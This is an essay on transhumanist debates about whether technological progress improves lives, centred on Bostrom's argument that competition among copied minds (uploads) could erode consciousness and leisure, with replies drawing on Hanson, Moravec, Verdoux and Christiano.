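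People also know something about why past progress happened. In version 2.6 of the Extropian Principles, Max More pointed to research as well as market prices, saying that more people were working on ageing, computing and medicine than in all of earlier history. Someone who knows what caused a trend can forecast much better than someone who only extends a line on a graph.

The reply works for living standards but not for survival. No generation can find human extinction in its own past, so humanity's survival through the nuclear age is weak evidence of how good its chances were.

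Knowing the causes of progress also lets us ask whether they will last. Bostrom's other objection is that even if progress has been nearly inevitable so far, it could stop when conditions change. Thomas Henry Huxley argued more generally in 1888, in a passage Hughes quotes, that whether evolution modifies organisms upward or downward depends on the conditions to which they are adapting.

Bostrom applied this to income. Average income has risen because the world economy has grown faster than the population. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, average income rises by about 2 per cent a year. If the two rates are swapped, average income falls by about 2 per cent a year, even though the economy is still growing.

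Population growth has stayed low because most people in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support, and because human reproduction is slow, since a couple can have about one child a year and each child takes around fifteen years to mature. Bostrom saw no reason why either should last. Human desires took shape before modern contraception, and a population that stayed in present conditions long enough would probably come to want more children, through genetic or cultural change. He gave the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and whose women had nine children on average. Uploads could double their numbers within days without any such change, and average income would fall towards subsistence unless something limited the copying.

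Max More expected space settlement to provide immensely more energy and materials, but this would only postpone the problem. Even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, while the number of copies can grow exponentially.

The forces that extropians credited for progress could thus all keep working without making the average person better off. Prices would still encourage invention and researchers would still make discoveries, but past growth raised incomes only because people reproduced slowly, which neither markets nor science brought about by themselves. Bostrom wanted to weaken confidence in the Panglossian view, not to predict this outcome, and he thought "a more agnostic stance" fitted the evidence better.

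### Was it progress at all?

The argument so far assumes that the past few centuries were an improvement. Bostrom thought they were, but he distinguished technological power from improvement more carefully than More did. In his view, transhumanism does not entail technological optimism. The same technologies could also cause enormous harm, including extinction, or slowly erode things that people care about but neglect while pursuing material gain, such as their relationships. In a 2009 passage that Hughes quotes, Bostrom wrote that it was "far from a conceptual truth" that greater technological capability makes things go better.

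The principle of Perpetual Progress makes this easy to overlook, because it describes progress as overcoming constraints. Most people would welcome an advance in biology that removed a constraint on how long they can live, but the same advance might also remove constraints that keep a stranger from making a plague cheaply.

Verdoux (2009) went much further in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* and rejected the belief in progress altogether. Verdoux, a pen name of the philosopher now known as Émile P. Torres, complained that transhumanists had not analysed what progress means or offered a solid empirical argument that it had occurred.

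One of Verdoux's arguments concerns existential risks, which Bostrom defined as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom listed 23 categories of them, nearly all products of technology. Before 1945 there were one or two, chiefly the impact of a large asteroid or comet. Verdoux calculated a 12- to 23-fold increase within a century. The count means little, since it depends on how finely one divides the categories, and four of the 23 are labelled "something unforeseen".

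Verdoux's stronger argument compares the probabilities of natural and technological catastrophe. An asteroid a kilometre across hits Earth about once every half a million years, a chance of roughly one in 5,000 per century. Bostrom put the risk of self-annihilation over the next century at no less than 25 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that intelligent life would not survive the century at 50 per cent. These are personal judgments and may be far too high. But even if the true figure were 1 per cent, the danger from technology would be fifty times the danger from such asteroids. Living standards could therefore have risen while humanity's prospects for survival worsened.

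Verdoux also accused transhumanists of counting the problems that technology solves and ignoring those it creates. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, had discussed an army of police nanobots that would protect the world from runaway self-replicating machines. If it worked, people would be about as safe as before anyone built such machines, but with more expense and anxiety. This is a fair way to judge nanobots but a poor way to judge a vaccine against a disease that was killing children long before there was any industry, unless one blames technology for the disease too.

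Verdoux drew on the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who had used skeletons, epidemiology and studies of living hunter-gatherers to argue that health declined after people took up farming, and that for most of them it did not clearly improve until the nineteenth or even the twentieth century. Kurzweil had compared modern life with the poor, short and disease-ridden lives of a few centuries ago. By Cohen's account, European city dwellers between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and shortest-lived people in history, so almost any other conditions would look like progress compared with theirs.

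This last argument is the most damaging to the extropian forecast, though it does not show that progress is an illusion. Cohen agreed that health had recently improved, at least for the affluent, and More had this improvement in mind. But if Cohen was right, technology advanced for around ten thousand years while most people's health stayed the same or got worse. Farmers produced far more food than hunters and gatherers, and used much of it to feed more people. Bostrom feared this pattern would return with uploads, and it makes the past two centuries look more like an exception than the rule.

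Verdoux still supported transhumanism as the least dangerous course available, a position he called "rational capitulationism". He saw dangers in giving up technology too. A ban on genetic engineering, for example, would have to apply worldwide, and it would drive research underground, where amateurs would work with dangerous tools and no supervision. Hughes accepted much of the criticism but objected that capitulation does not inspire anyone. He preferred the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's phrase "optimism of the will and pessimism of the intellect". This comes close to keeping More's advice about attitude while dropping his forecast.

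By then the wider movement was changing its language. In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of Humanity+ (formerly the World Transhumanist Association) adopted a new Transhumanist Declaration. It warned of realistic scenarios, some drastic and others subtle, in which people would lose most or all of what they value, and added that "not all change is progress". Hughes and Goertzel both voted for it. More wrote in Metanexus that year that transhumanists now put a heavy emphasis on risk, and that he thought it had gone too far.

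## How could competition among posthumans destroy what has value?

Bostrom thought that competition could eventually eliminate things like singing and loving one's children, even from a civilisation that kept growing richer, cleverer and more complex. Falling incomes would make life harder for uploads, but poor people can still do both. Bostrom circulated a draft of the argument in May 2001, three years before he published *The Future of Human Evolution*.

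Bostrom had been approaching the idea for years on the extropians list. In *Attractors and Values*, Bostrom (1997) asked which goals a civilisation might end up pursuing once it could get almost anything it wanted. His candidates included pleasure, religious experience and "maximal reproduction", and he wondered whether Darwinian reasoning favoured reproduction when several value systems compete. In late 1998 Hal Finney told the list about an evolutionary simulation in which trivial strategies kept taking over, so its designers had to add special rules. Bostrom replied that people adjust such simulations until something interesting happens, and so may overestimate how likely the far future is to be complex. He thought that Sandberg, Hanson and perhaps More expected trade-offs and diminishing returns to let many strategies coexist. He leaned towards Yudkowsky's view that posthuman society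 might be brittle and collapse into some simple state.

By 2001 his argument no longer depended on the collapse. In the later paper, he assumes that no sudden catastrophe happens and that complexity keeps increasing, roughly as the extropians hoped, and asks what could still go wrong.

### The argument step by step

1. Technology will make it possible to copy minds, alter them and recombine their parts.
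2. Minds will differ in how much they spend on things that do not help them spread, and their copies will mostly inherit these differences.
3. Types that gain resources and copy themselves faster will come to make up more of the whole.
4. Under those conditions, consciousness and the activities that people enjoy for their own sake may slow a type down.
5. If they do, and nobody changes the fitness function, the minds that keep them will die out or shrink to a tiny share.
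6. Either outcome would be a disaster, however productive the remaining minds were.

If uploading works, the first three steps are fairly safe. Bostrom thought at least some people alive today would make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to do it. Sebastian Hagen, one of his first readers, supported this prediction when he said that becoming a mind that only works might be "among the first things I'd do after uploading". Michael Wilson (2004) quoted him in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, part of a discussion of the finished paper in autumn 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about the most extreme future technologies.

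Step 4 is the doubtful one, and Bostrom claimed only that it might be true. He wrote that there was no strong reason either for or against assuming that evolution would take such a course by default, and that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", so nobody can cite it as a forecast of doom. To answer him, an optimist has to show that step 4 is unlikely, since Bostrom already acknowledged that it is speculative.

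### Minds that hire out their faculties

Bostrom called his first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate the modules of a mind, which handle particular jobs such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different people. The modules may need training before they can communicate. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so others adopt the standard too. If several standards survive, some modules specialise in translating between them.

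An upload who needs to do her accounts can now rent an arithmetic module for a few minutes instead of maintaining her own. She can hire a professional language module to put her thoughts into words. Eventually she can pay an executive module to scan her goals and manage her life to achieve them, which it does better than she would. Each purchase saves her money, and she might sensibly agree to every one. Uploads who prefer to do things themselves enjoy it, as people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient than their neighbours and lose ground to them over time.

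The economy might eventually contain single modules and vast colonies of modules but nothing resembling a human mind. Bostrom compared the colonies to corporations and states, which are very complex but which most people do not believe have feelings beyond those of their members. He compared single modules to pieces of computer code, or to a diseased part of the brain, which nobody thinks a surgeon harms by removing it to help the rest. If only something like a whole mind can be conscious, this society would have enormous wealth and nobody to benefit from it, so Bostrom called it "an uninhabited society". He did not object to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines were conscious and had a welfare that mattered.

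The scenario resembles the agoric computing that More admired, in which programs buy services from each other without access to the others' internal workings. As far as anyone knows, ordinary programs lose nothing by this because they were never conscious.

The scenario can come true only if hired parts are more efficient than whole minds, and Bostrom conceded that they might not be. An arithmetic module might work well only with a language module built to fit it, and both might need a matching executive module. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding outside suppliers and bargaining with them costs money, so it is often cheaper to employ someone. A mind might similarly keep its own arithmetic module if explaining a problem to a hired one took longer than solving it.

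Bostrom referred to this literature but did not apply it in detail. He answered that human-type minds may be the best design only for creatures limited by human neurology. A brain cannot copy one of its modules or send large amounts of information straight into another brain. Uploads could do both, which would reduce the costs that, on Coase's theory, make it worth keeping work inside a firm.

The argument also depends on the colonies being unconscious, which is harder to establish. A human brain consists of specialised parts too, and More had compared it to an economy with nobody in charge. Presumably no part of it is conscious alone, yet the whole brain is. A colony might be conscious for the same reason if its modules exchanged information as richly as the regions of a brain do. Bostrom allowed for this, saying that the value of such alien systems may depend on exactly what they are like.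 But a customer who rents an arithmetic module only needs its sums to be right, so the market would give nobody a reason to find out whether a colony is conscious.

### Conscious workers with no leisure

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", everyone stays conscious but loses most of what makes consciousness worth having. Bostrom listed humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport among the activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People enjoy them because such tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, however, the fittest way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", such as repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

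Competition could destroy what has value through many small changes. Suppose one upload gets bored with games slightly sooner than the others and works an extra half hour a day. She earns more and can pay for more copies of herself, which share her temperament. Some of those copies edit themselves to care even less about games, and they earn still more. After enough rounds, most of the population descends from uploads who gave up a little more than their rivals, although none of them set out to abolish games.

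The drudgery might not be unpleasant. A worker who loves checking decimal places would probably do it better than one who hates it, so selection might produce contented drudges. Someone who thinks that only pleasure has intrinsic value would object little to this outcome. Bostrom had remarked in 1998 that a universe transformed into "a giant pleasure-machine" might be simple without being boring to those inside it. But selection would favour enjoyment only while it improved the work, and would favour fear or indifference if they worked better. Most people also value friendship and art for more than the pleasure they bring, and would think that contented drudges were missing something.

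### A difference of one percentage point

Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose that anyone can earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth, with continuous growth. Pure maximisers reinvest everything. Eudaemonic agents, Bostrom's term for those who stay conscious and do some things for their own sake, spend a tenth of their earnings on music, friends and games, so their wealth grows by 9 per cent. If they start with 99 per cent of all wealth, their share after $t$ years is

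$$\frac{99e^{0.09t}}{99e^{0.09t} + e^{0.10t}} = \frac{99}{99 + e^{0.01t}}$$

Hardly anyone would notice a change for a long time. After 230 years the eudaemonic agents still own 91 per cent. Their share falls to half after $100 \ln 99$, or about 460 years, and to 1 per cent after about 919. Their absolute wealth doubles roughly every eight years throughout, so every generation is far richer than the one before.

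Among uploads, this shift in wealth might take years rather than centuries. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), imagined an upload on a fast computer living through a year of experience in an hour. If the economy ran only a hundred times faster than the one in the example, both growth rates would be a hundred times higher, and the eudaemonic agents' share of wealth would fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about nine years.

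Bostrom distinguished two ways competitors can beat a species. They can take over its resources until it dies out, which is the usual result in nature. In the milder kind of defeat, which the example describes, the species survives, perhaps without any drop in numbers, but its share of the population and of total wealth keeps falling.

However, the mild version would probably not last. In 919 years of growth at 9 per cent, the eudaemonic agents' wealth would multiply by almost $10^{36}$, and no economy that needs matter and energy could sustain that. Once total wealth stopped growing, their competitors' advantage would continue to shrink their share, and a smaller share would then mean less wealth. If the total had been fixed from the start, the eudaemonic agents would have ended with about a hundredth of their initial wealth. Bostrom also doubted that property rights would protect them indefinitely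 from richer and more efficient neighbours.

But Bostrom thought that even the milder defeat would be a disaster, because of the "tremendous loss of opportunity". The maximisers would take over space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have used for something more meaningful. In the example, the eudaemonic agents' share falls, but in year 919 they own exactly as much as they would have if the maximisers had never existed, so a falling share is not a loss in itself. Bostrom accepted this, since he wrote that agents of other kinds could be beneficial on balance if they increased the total resources available. The loss begins when both groups want the same resources and the maximisers get them.

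How bad that would be depends on what one wants from the future. People who care about how much good it contains will see a galaxy full of drudgery with one happy solar system as a catastrophe. Those who mainly want happy communities to exist and last may think things have turned out fairly well. Bostrom's definition of existential risk fits the first view, since it includes a drastic loss of potential as well as extinction.

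The example also assumes that the maximisers keep their full advantage however common they become. The diminishing returns that he attributed to Sandberg and Hanson would shrink that advantage as the maximisers spread. If drab work became so crowded that the maximisers' growth fell to 9 per cent once they owned 80 per cent of all wealth, the shares would settle there and the eudaemonic agents would keep a fifth. This is a serious reply to the claim that one type must take over completely. But diminishing returns protect only what is useful and scarce, so they would protect eudaemonic agents only if staying conscious and enjoying life helped them do something that the maximisers could not do as well.

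### Why people can afford leisure now

Humans still throw parties, even though they are products of natural selection. Bostrom explains this partly in the same way he explained slow population growth, by arguing that human desires no longer match what would maximise reproduction. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm as often as sperm banks let him, and a woman with the same aim would donate eggs, but hardly anyone does this. For most of the human past, people who wanted sex and cared for their children had descendants whether or not they wanted descendants as such, so a separate desire for descendants never had to evolve.

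The mismatch is large enough to measure. In a 2001 twin study by K. M. Kirk that Bostrom cited, university-educated women had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, and Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher fitness than women of other religions. Bostrom suggested in 2009 that people might in time evolve a reluctance to spend so many years in education. The economist Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that whenever the poor became better off, more of their children would survive, until there was again only enough food for subsistence. Bostrom thought that in an unchanging world Malthus "would eventually be vindicated".

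Parents who have two children can spend on holidays the money that might have fed a third and a fourth. Uploads who copied themselves freely would soon use up any such surplus, until a day's work paid for little more than a day's computing. An upload who stopped work an hour early to listen to music might then be unable to pay for the computer she runs on. A welfare programme could not solve this by guaranteeing every upload a minimum income. Bostrom pointed out that if each new copy had a right to the same payment, the programme would go bankrupt very quickly, however fast the economy grew.

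The mismatch explains how people can pay for leisure, but not why they want it. Bostrom noted that humans already did many apparently useless things in the Pleistocene, long before contraception or modern wealth. Their desires presumably suited their circumstances well enough then. Dancing and joking must therefore have been useful or been by-products of something useful, and if they were useful once, they might be again.

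### Could play and art survive as signals?

The best candidate for such a use is signalling. A peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous, and a sickly peacock could not grow a splendid one. Peahens have evolved to find splendid tails attractive because they are a reliable sign of health. Human displays may work similarly. Improvising a funny poem shows a quick mind, and giving a lavish party shows that the host has money and friends. If future minds also had qualities that others could not see directly, they might keep music, play and even consciousness to demonstrate those qualities. Bostrom thought this possibility hard to rule out, but he gave three reasons not to count on it.

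Bostrom's weakest reason is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, while uploads can reproduce without mates. Displays can also be meant for other audiences. Bostrom himself quoted a paper by Eric Kansa that describes Moon landings as prestige contests between nations. Uploads would still want to impress employers, customers and allies.

His better reason was that minds might find ways to prove their qualities using fewer resources. A bank deciding whether to lend someone money looks at her accounts and takes little notice of her watch. In the future, auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify that it has the skill or loyalty it claims. The certificate would be hard to fake, but an honest mind could get one with far fewer resources than a flamboyant display requires. An employer might also test an upload by running a copy of her for an afternoon. Signals would then survive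 mainly where people wanted to know something that neither an inspection nor a trial could reveal.

Bostrom still worried that many costly signals are not worth having. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth to outdo each other. Gang violence and the pursuit of fashion can also be costly signals. Bostrom thought that humour, music and poetry plausibly make life better apart from any social benefit, but he saw no reason to expect future minds to choose those as their signals.

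Even if they did choose music, selection would preserve their performance but not necessarily their enjoyment of it. A listener who judges an upload's mind by her playing hears the same notes whether or not the upload enjoys playing them. Enjoyment would last only if it was the most efficient way to make someone practise. It probably is for humans, who find it hard to practise for years without it, but an upload could copy the skill from someone else instead of practising.

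### Does consciousness cost anything?

Selection would act against consciousness directly only if unconscious minds could do the same work with fewer resources. Jeff Medina, a subscriber to SL4, doubted that they could. He was responding to the claim that human qualia result from flaws in how people observe their own minds. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain. Wilson quoted and answered Medina's objection in his post of 1 October 2004.

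Medina argued that an engineer would gain nothing of value by removing qualia from a mind. He wrote that blind and colour-blind people are no fitter than people with normal vision. He could imagine cases in which experience gets in the way, as when pain makes it hard to think or someone cannot stop staring at shiny objects. But he attributed the problem to the link between the experience and the behaviour, which an engineer could change without changing the experience. He also doubted that anyone could remove consciousness from a sufficiently intelligent mind that thinks about its own thinking.

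Wilson replied that human subjectivity is inefficient because it is irrational and comes from a lack of information. People do not reason from consistent probabilities, and they have limited insight into their own minds. He wrote that over the long run a rational agent will always achieve its goals more efficiently than an irrational one. A designer who insisted on something like human experience would therefore get a less efficient mind from the same computer, perhaps massively less. He also did not think an engineer could change what a pain makes someone do without changing the pain itself, since the link between an experience and behavior is a large part of what makes it that experience.

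Medina's comparison with blindness does not settle the question, because a blind person lacks visual information as well as visual experience. A fair test would compare two minds that receive the same information, only one of which experiences it, but nobody knew how to build such a pair.

But Wilson mostly answered a different question. By subjectivity he meant all the human biases, blind spots and misleading self-images, which plausibly waste computing power. He also said that perfectly rational minds would be more aware of their own workings than humans are. If so, he had shown that efficient minds would be very unlike human ones, but they might still have experiences of their own. He was unsure whether a mind that reasoned without qualia, and used them only to reflect on its reasoning, would count as having lost them. He took comfort in thinking that human minds could be improved enormously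 without removing subjectivity at all.

Bostrom's outsourcing uploads lose consciousness as a side effect of selling or replacing the parts that together produced it. He did not say that consciousness slows a mind down. Medina's argument about engineering qualia out of an intact mind does not address this loss through outsourcing. His doubt that a highly intelligent, self-reflective mind could lack consciousness is more relevant, since it might also apply to the colonies of modules. If all such systems are conscious, the first scenario fails, but this does not affect the second, whose workers were conscious all along.

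### Are fitter successors worthier?

Some transhumanists accepted that competition might destroy much of what humans value but did not regret it. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who had given the keynote at the first extropian conference, wrote that even immortals could survive in the long run only through "change in directions not of your own choosing", because their competitors and predators would keep improving. Robin Hanson (2000), in *Re: Moravec article available*, told the extropians list that he especially liked this section of Moravec's essay.

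In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social and economic effects of the robots Moravec expected. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, Moravec called these effects "largely irrelevant", since people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had been part of life on Earth from the start, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". He asked whether it matters to people now that the dinosaurs are extinct. When Dery objected that he would not compare failed reptiles to people at the bottom of the economic ladder, Moravec answered that he would.

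Goertzel thought that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and Moravec sounded gentler elsewhere. In a 1995 Wired interview with Charles Platt, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that robots would be "a continuation of us". He thought they would no more make humanity extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct. In another excerpt from that collection, he predicted a swarm of competing machines that would rarely go to war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". But even without being attacked, the eudaemonic agents in the growth example lose nearly all their share of wealth.

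Bostrom referred readers to two of Moravec's books but did not discuss these remarks. He did consider the idea that fitter agents are worthier owners of the world's resources. He thought few people would say this openly, though some might half believe it out of respect for the natural order or a feeling that might makes right. He asked such people to imagine a plague that killed every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but their victory would not be good.

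The analogy fully refutes the view that survival proves worth. It also answers Moravec's question about the dinosaurs. Nobody left after the plague would mind that the mammals were gone, but their extinction would be just as great a loss.

Moravec's comparison with children is harder to dismiss. Pathogens would not carry on anything that mammals cared about, but robots might carry on much of what humans care about, and most parents are glad to have children who will outlive them and live differently. Bostrom agreed that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. He disagreed with Moravec about what the successors would be like, which descent from humans does not determine. For example, the module colonies of the first scenario might feel nothing, even though they would descend from human minds through an unbroken series of sensible purchases.

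On SL4, Hagen asked what right people had to call such a society worthless when they understood neither it nor objective morality, if there was such a thing. Wilson answered that the possible futures were competing with each other, so anyone trying to avoid extinction also had to decide what to aim for. Hagen had a point, since people might well fail to recognise welfare in a mind very unlike their own. But Bostrom called the colonies' world valueless on the assumption that it contained no being whose welfare mattered, not because it was strange. If a colony turned out to have experiences, they would count by his own standard.

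## Would free markets protect minds that value more than growth?

A libertarian could accept everything Bostrom wrote about competition and still see no need for anyone to control it. People who value conscious, playful lives will pay for them, and if their property is secure, they can keep paying however productive everyone else becomes. A retired teacher with a pension and a house can spend every morning in her garden, even if a hedge fund across town earns a thousand times as much.

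Productive neighbours may even enrich an upload who values more than growth. Suppose she owns a computer that can run ten minds and needs only one place for herself. Uploads who never rest can pay more for the other nine places than uploads who take Sundays off, so her rents rise as selection makes her tenants more industrious. Bostrom observed that hardly anyone today thinks the state should tax investment to encourage enjoyment, since people can decide for themselves how much to invest and how much to spend on enjoyment. In these terms, unconscious modules and tireless workers would be investments, and music bought with their earnings would be consumption.

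However, this reply covers only people who own something. Once others had copied themselves freely, an upload with only her work to sell would still earn little more than the price of her computing time. More held that everyone owns herself, but owning herself would not give this upload money for electricity. The landlady is safe, but a copy she makes of herself starts with nothing unless she shares her estate, and if she divides it equally among a thousand copies, they are all poor. Secure property could therefore keep some playful lives going, but how many would depend on who owned what at the start and how often the owners copied themselves.

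Bostrom doubted that even the owners would be safe. They might lose their property, they or their heirs might stop caring about what it was meant to pay for, and too few people might set aside money to keep such lives going after their own deaths.

### Robbery and legislation

Bostrom imagined that powerful maximisers might seize other agents' property in a coup or a long series of small raids, or more subtly by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Suppose the law in a society of uploads requires everyone to pay the same yearly fee for each computer they own. A firm of tireless workers earns its fee in an afternoon, but a concert hall earns so little that it has to sell a few of its computers each year to pay. After some decades the firm owns the hall, though nobody has broken the law.

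Eudaemonic agents could also rob people or lobby for laws, but they would have less to spend on weapons and lobbyists, so Bostrom expected them to lose more property in these ways than they gained. Perhaps a market could survive a fair amount of theft, as Max More thought, but even small losses would compound for the owners. Someone who loses an extra 0.5% of her wealth every year will have, after 460 years, only about a tenth of what she would otherwise have had.

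Bostrom then argued the other side. When two species compete for the same food, the less efficient one usually dies out, but animals cannot make treaties. A war among posthumans would probably be fought between shifting alliances, each containing both eudaemonic agents and maximisers. Minds might also be able to let others inspect their motives and prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Alliances that needed members would then have to offer good terms, and eudaemonic agents on the winning side would stay safe because their allies could never turn on them.

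This is a real reason to think some eudaemonic agents would survive, but it gives little support to the free market. Their safety would depend on a permanent alliance strong enough to enforce its own rules. They would also need something to offer before the war ended, and the war would have to end without anyone using a weapon that killed everyone. Bostrom thought war a destructive and risky way to reach a peace that people might be able to arrange beforehand.

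### Owners who change their minds

Property also protects a way of life only while its owners want to live that way. Bostrom pointed out that the first eudaemonic agents would have to live forever without changing their preferences, or reproduce almost entirely in ways that passed those preferences on undiluted. If some of them changed, at least as many agents would have to change in the other direction to offset them.

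A wealthy upload who loves concerts might install an improvement that lets her concentrate for a month at a time, then find that concerts feel like interruptions. If she sold her piano and invested the money, her wealth would no longer support any music, even though nobody had robbed her. If the owners of a thousandth of the remaining eudaemonic wealth changed like this every year and nobody changed back, the fraction left after $t$ years would be about $e^{-0.001t}$. That is 37 per cent after a thousand years and less than 1 per cent after five thousand.

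Uploads could prevent simple copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. Changes that come from learning or self-improvement are harder to prevent. Bostrom suggested that people might make "safety pacts", in which an upload appoints a copy of herself to oversee an alteration and lets the copy reverse it within some period. If the concert lover sold the piano after an alteration, her copy would presumably reverse the change.

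But an overseer who reverses every change that the earlier self would have disliked will also reverse changes that people are later glad of. Many people who love opera would once have hated the idea of becoming opera lovers. This problem is greater for extropians than for most people, because values would change more in a society that followed More's principle of self-transformation than in one that left human nature alone.

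### Paying for lives after one's own

Bostrom's remaining doubt concerns people who want conscious, playful lives to exist long after they themselves are gone. Economists would call the survival of such lives a public good, because one person's satisfaction in it doesn't reduce anyone else's and nobody can exclude those who paid nothing. Markets tend to provide too little of a public good because each person can hope that others will pay for it.

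Suppose a million people would each give 100 dollars to ensure that someone is still singing in ten thousand years, and a fund of 50 million dollars would be enough. The result would be worth twice its cost to them. But if each gift of 50 dollars raises the chance of success by one in a million, the giver gets only a hundredth of a cent's worth of what she wants. She sensibly spends the money on something else, as does everyone else, and the fund is never raised.

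Libertarians have a partial answer to this. People could each pledge 50 dollars on condition that enough others did the same, and get their money back if the fund fell short. Nobody would risk wasting money on a fund that failed, though each person could still hope the others would reach the target without her. People also support cathedrals and nature reserves they expect to outlast them, without calculating what their own gift achieves.

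This doubt does not apply to an upload who wants to listen to music herself, because she gets the full benefit of what she spends on it. If the owners of eudaemonic wealth lived indefinitely and kept their property and tastes, eudaemonic lives would be fewer than people collectively wanted but would not disappear. The public-good problem becomes dangerous mainly after theft or changing tastes have reduced the number of people who pay to live this way themselves.

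### Stars without owners

Bostrom noted that even perfect protection of property would cover only what somebody already owned, and almost everything in the universe has no owner. He relied on *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), which worked out what might happen if colonists raced to claim the stars. Hanson announced the paper on the extropians list that March, and the people he thanked for comments included Bostrom, Chislenko, Finney and Sandberg.

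Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Some astronomers had argued that selection favours restraint. Michael Papagiannis, for example, thought civilisations bent on material growth would destroy themselves, leaving a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Hanson objected that such theories rested on astronomers' intuitions about society, and asked what economics would predict if colonists with many different aims kept spreading outwards.

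In his model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which eventually launches seeds of its own. A colony that waits longer has more resources and can launch more seeds. Faster and tougher seeds cost more, and seeds that fly farther are more likely to hit something on the way. Suppose that a colony has resources $R(s)$ to spend on seeds after growing for $s$ years, that each seed costs $C$, and that $A$ seeds must set out for one to arrive. The number that can be expected to arrive is then $R(s)/(CA)$. If seeds travel a distance $x$ at speed $v$, the frontier moves at the highest speed that colonists can sustain:

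$$w = \max \frac{x}{s + x/v} \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{R(s)}{CA} \geq 1$$

At this speed, on average only one of a frontier colony's seeds survives to found another colony. Suppose instead that each colony launched a hundred seeds and two survived. A colony could then launch a little earlier or aim for a more distant star, accept that only one seed would survive, and pull ahead, so that its descendants became the new frontier.

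Colonists who spend anything on enjoyment fall behind. Suppose seeds take 20 years to fly ten light-years at half the speed of light, and a colony that puts everything into growth can launch its own seeds after 80 years. Its descendants advance ten light-years per century. A colony that also builds concert halls needs 85 years. After 100,000 years, the first group has travelled 10,000 light-years and the second about 9,520. By then, when the second group reaches a good star, the first has already held it for thousands of years. In the earlier example of the two growth rates, eudaemonic agents kept getting richer even as their share of wealth fell, but here the slower colonists get hardly any new stars.

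Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks behind. Colonists would use up whatever helped them move quickly and then leave. The result assumes that colonies differ in their aims, act independently and pass their aims on. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the race has gone on long enough for selection to take effect. Above all, it assumes that whoever reaches an oasis first gets to keep it. Hanson thought that property rights in empty oases would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

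He did not model secure claims, but if every star already had an owner, nobody would gain anything by arriving first. There would be no reason to burn a planet's worth of fuel to get there sooner, and the music lovers could travel to their own stars at leisure. More, who wanted private owners for the oceans and the air, would presumably have favoured the same solution.

But somebody would first have to decide who owned which star. The traditional libertarian rule, which goes back to John Locke, gives unowned land to the first person to work it, and that rule creates the race. Auctions or equal shares would avoid the race, but only if every group of settlers accepted the result before setting out.

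Enforcement would also have to begin early. Hanson (2008) pointed out in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that while the economy near Earth is growing quickly, it can send later, better-equipped expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Such reprisals become harder as growth slows. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, threats from home can no longer influence them.

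Hanson did not present this future as likely, but he estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. *Space races*, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, identifies one way those assumptions could fail. Settlement distances in Hanson's model are short, so selection acts over many generations. If *Space races* is right that settlers could instead make very long journeys using limited resources, small differences in speed would have few generations in which to add up.

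### Save first, enjoy later

The argument so far assumes that eudaemonic agents use their resources on what they value while they are still competing. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued that they could wait. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources first as someone who wants to fill it with copies of herself. The altruist can work, invest and defend herself just as a maximiser would, and use what she has gained when the competition is over. Selection would then favour people who care about the distant future, whatever they want from it, a trait Christiano calls "patience".

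In the growth example, the wealth of a eudaemonic agent who saved everything would grow at 10 per cent a year, like the maximisers', instead of 9. After 460 years she would own about a hundred times as much as an agent who had started with the same wealth but spent a tenth of her earnings, and she would not have fallen behind anyone.

Saving could work on Hanson's frontier as well. Colonists could give their seeds instructions to build concert halls once the frontier had moved on. A seed must carry a huge amount of information anyway, so these instructions would add very little to its weight. If the extra weight slowed the seed by one part in a billion, the seed would be ten light-years behind after a journey of ten billion light-years, which is less than it might lose through bad luck. The race would also end eventually, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently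 out of reach.

Hanson came partway to this view in 2008. He wrote that frontier colonists could occasionally leave a few settlers behind and still stay competitive for a long time, since selection would act only weakly against doing so. Those settlers could turn a dead region into a lively one. They could also keep it if, as he assumed, crossing space to conquer a developed oasis would take more resources than the oasis was worth. Life there would depend on the preferences of the colonists who had passed through long before. He thought these preferences might be "somewhat arbitrary", so music would have a chance, as would anything else the colonists wanted.

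Hanson's earlier paper also shows that selection may favour a narrow kind of patience. Colonists would come to have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns kept up with the frontier, but would care much less about anything far behind it, including the concert halls. Christiano's savers need to be patient about what the resources are ultimately for, and a race for speed does not directly select for that kind of patience.

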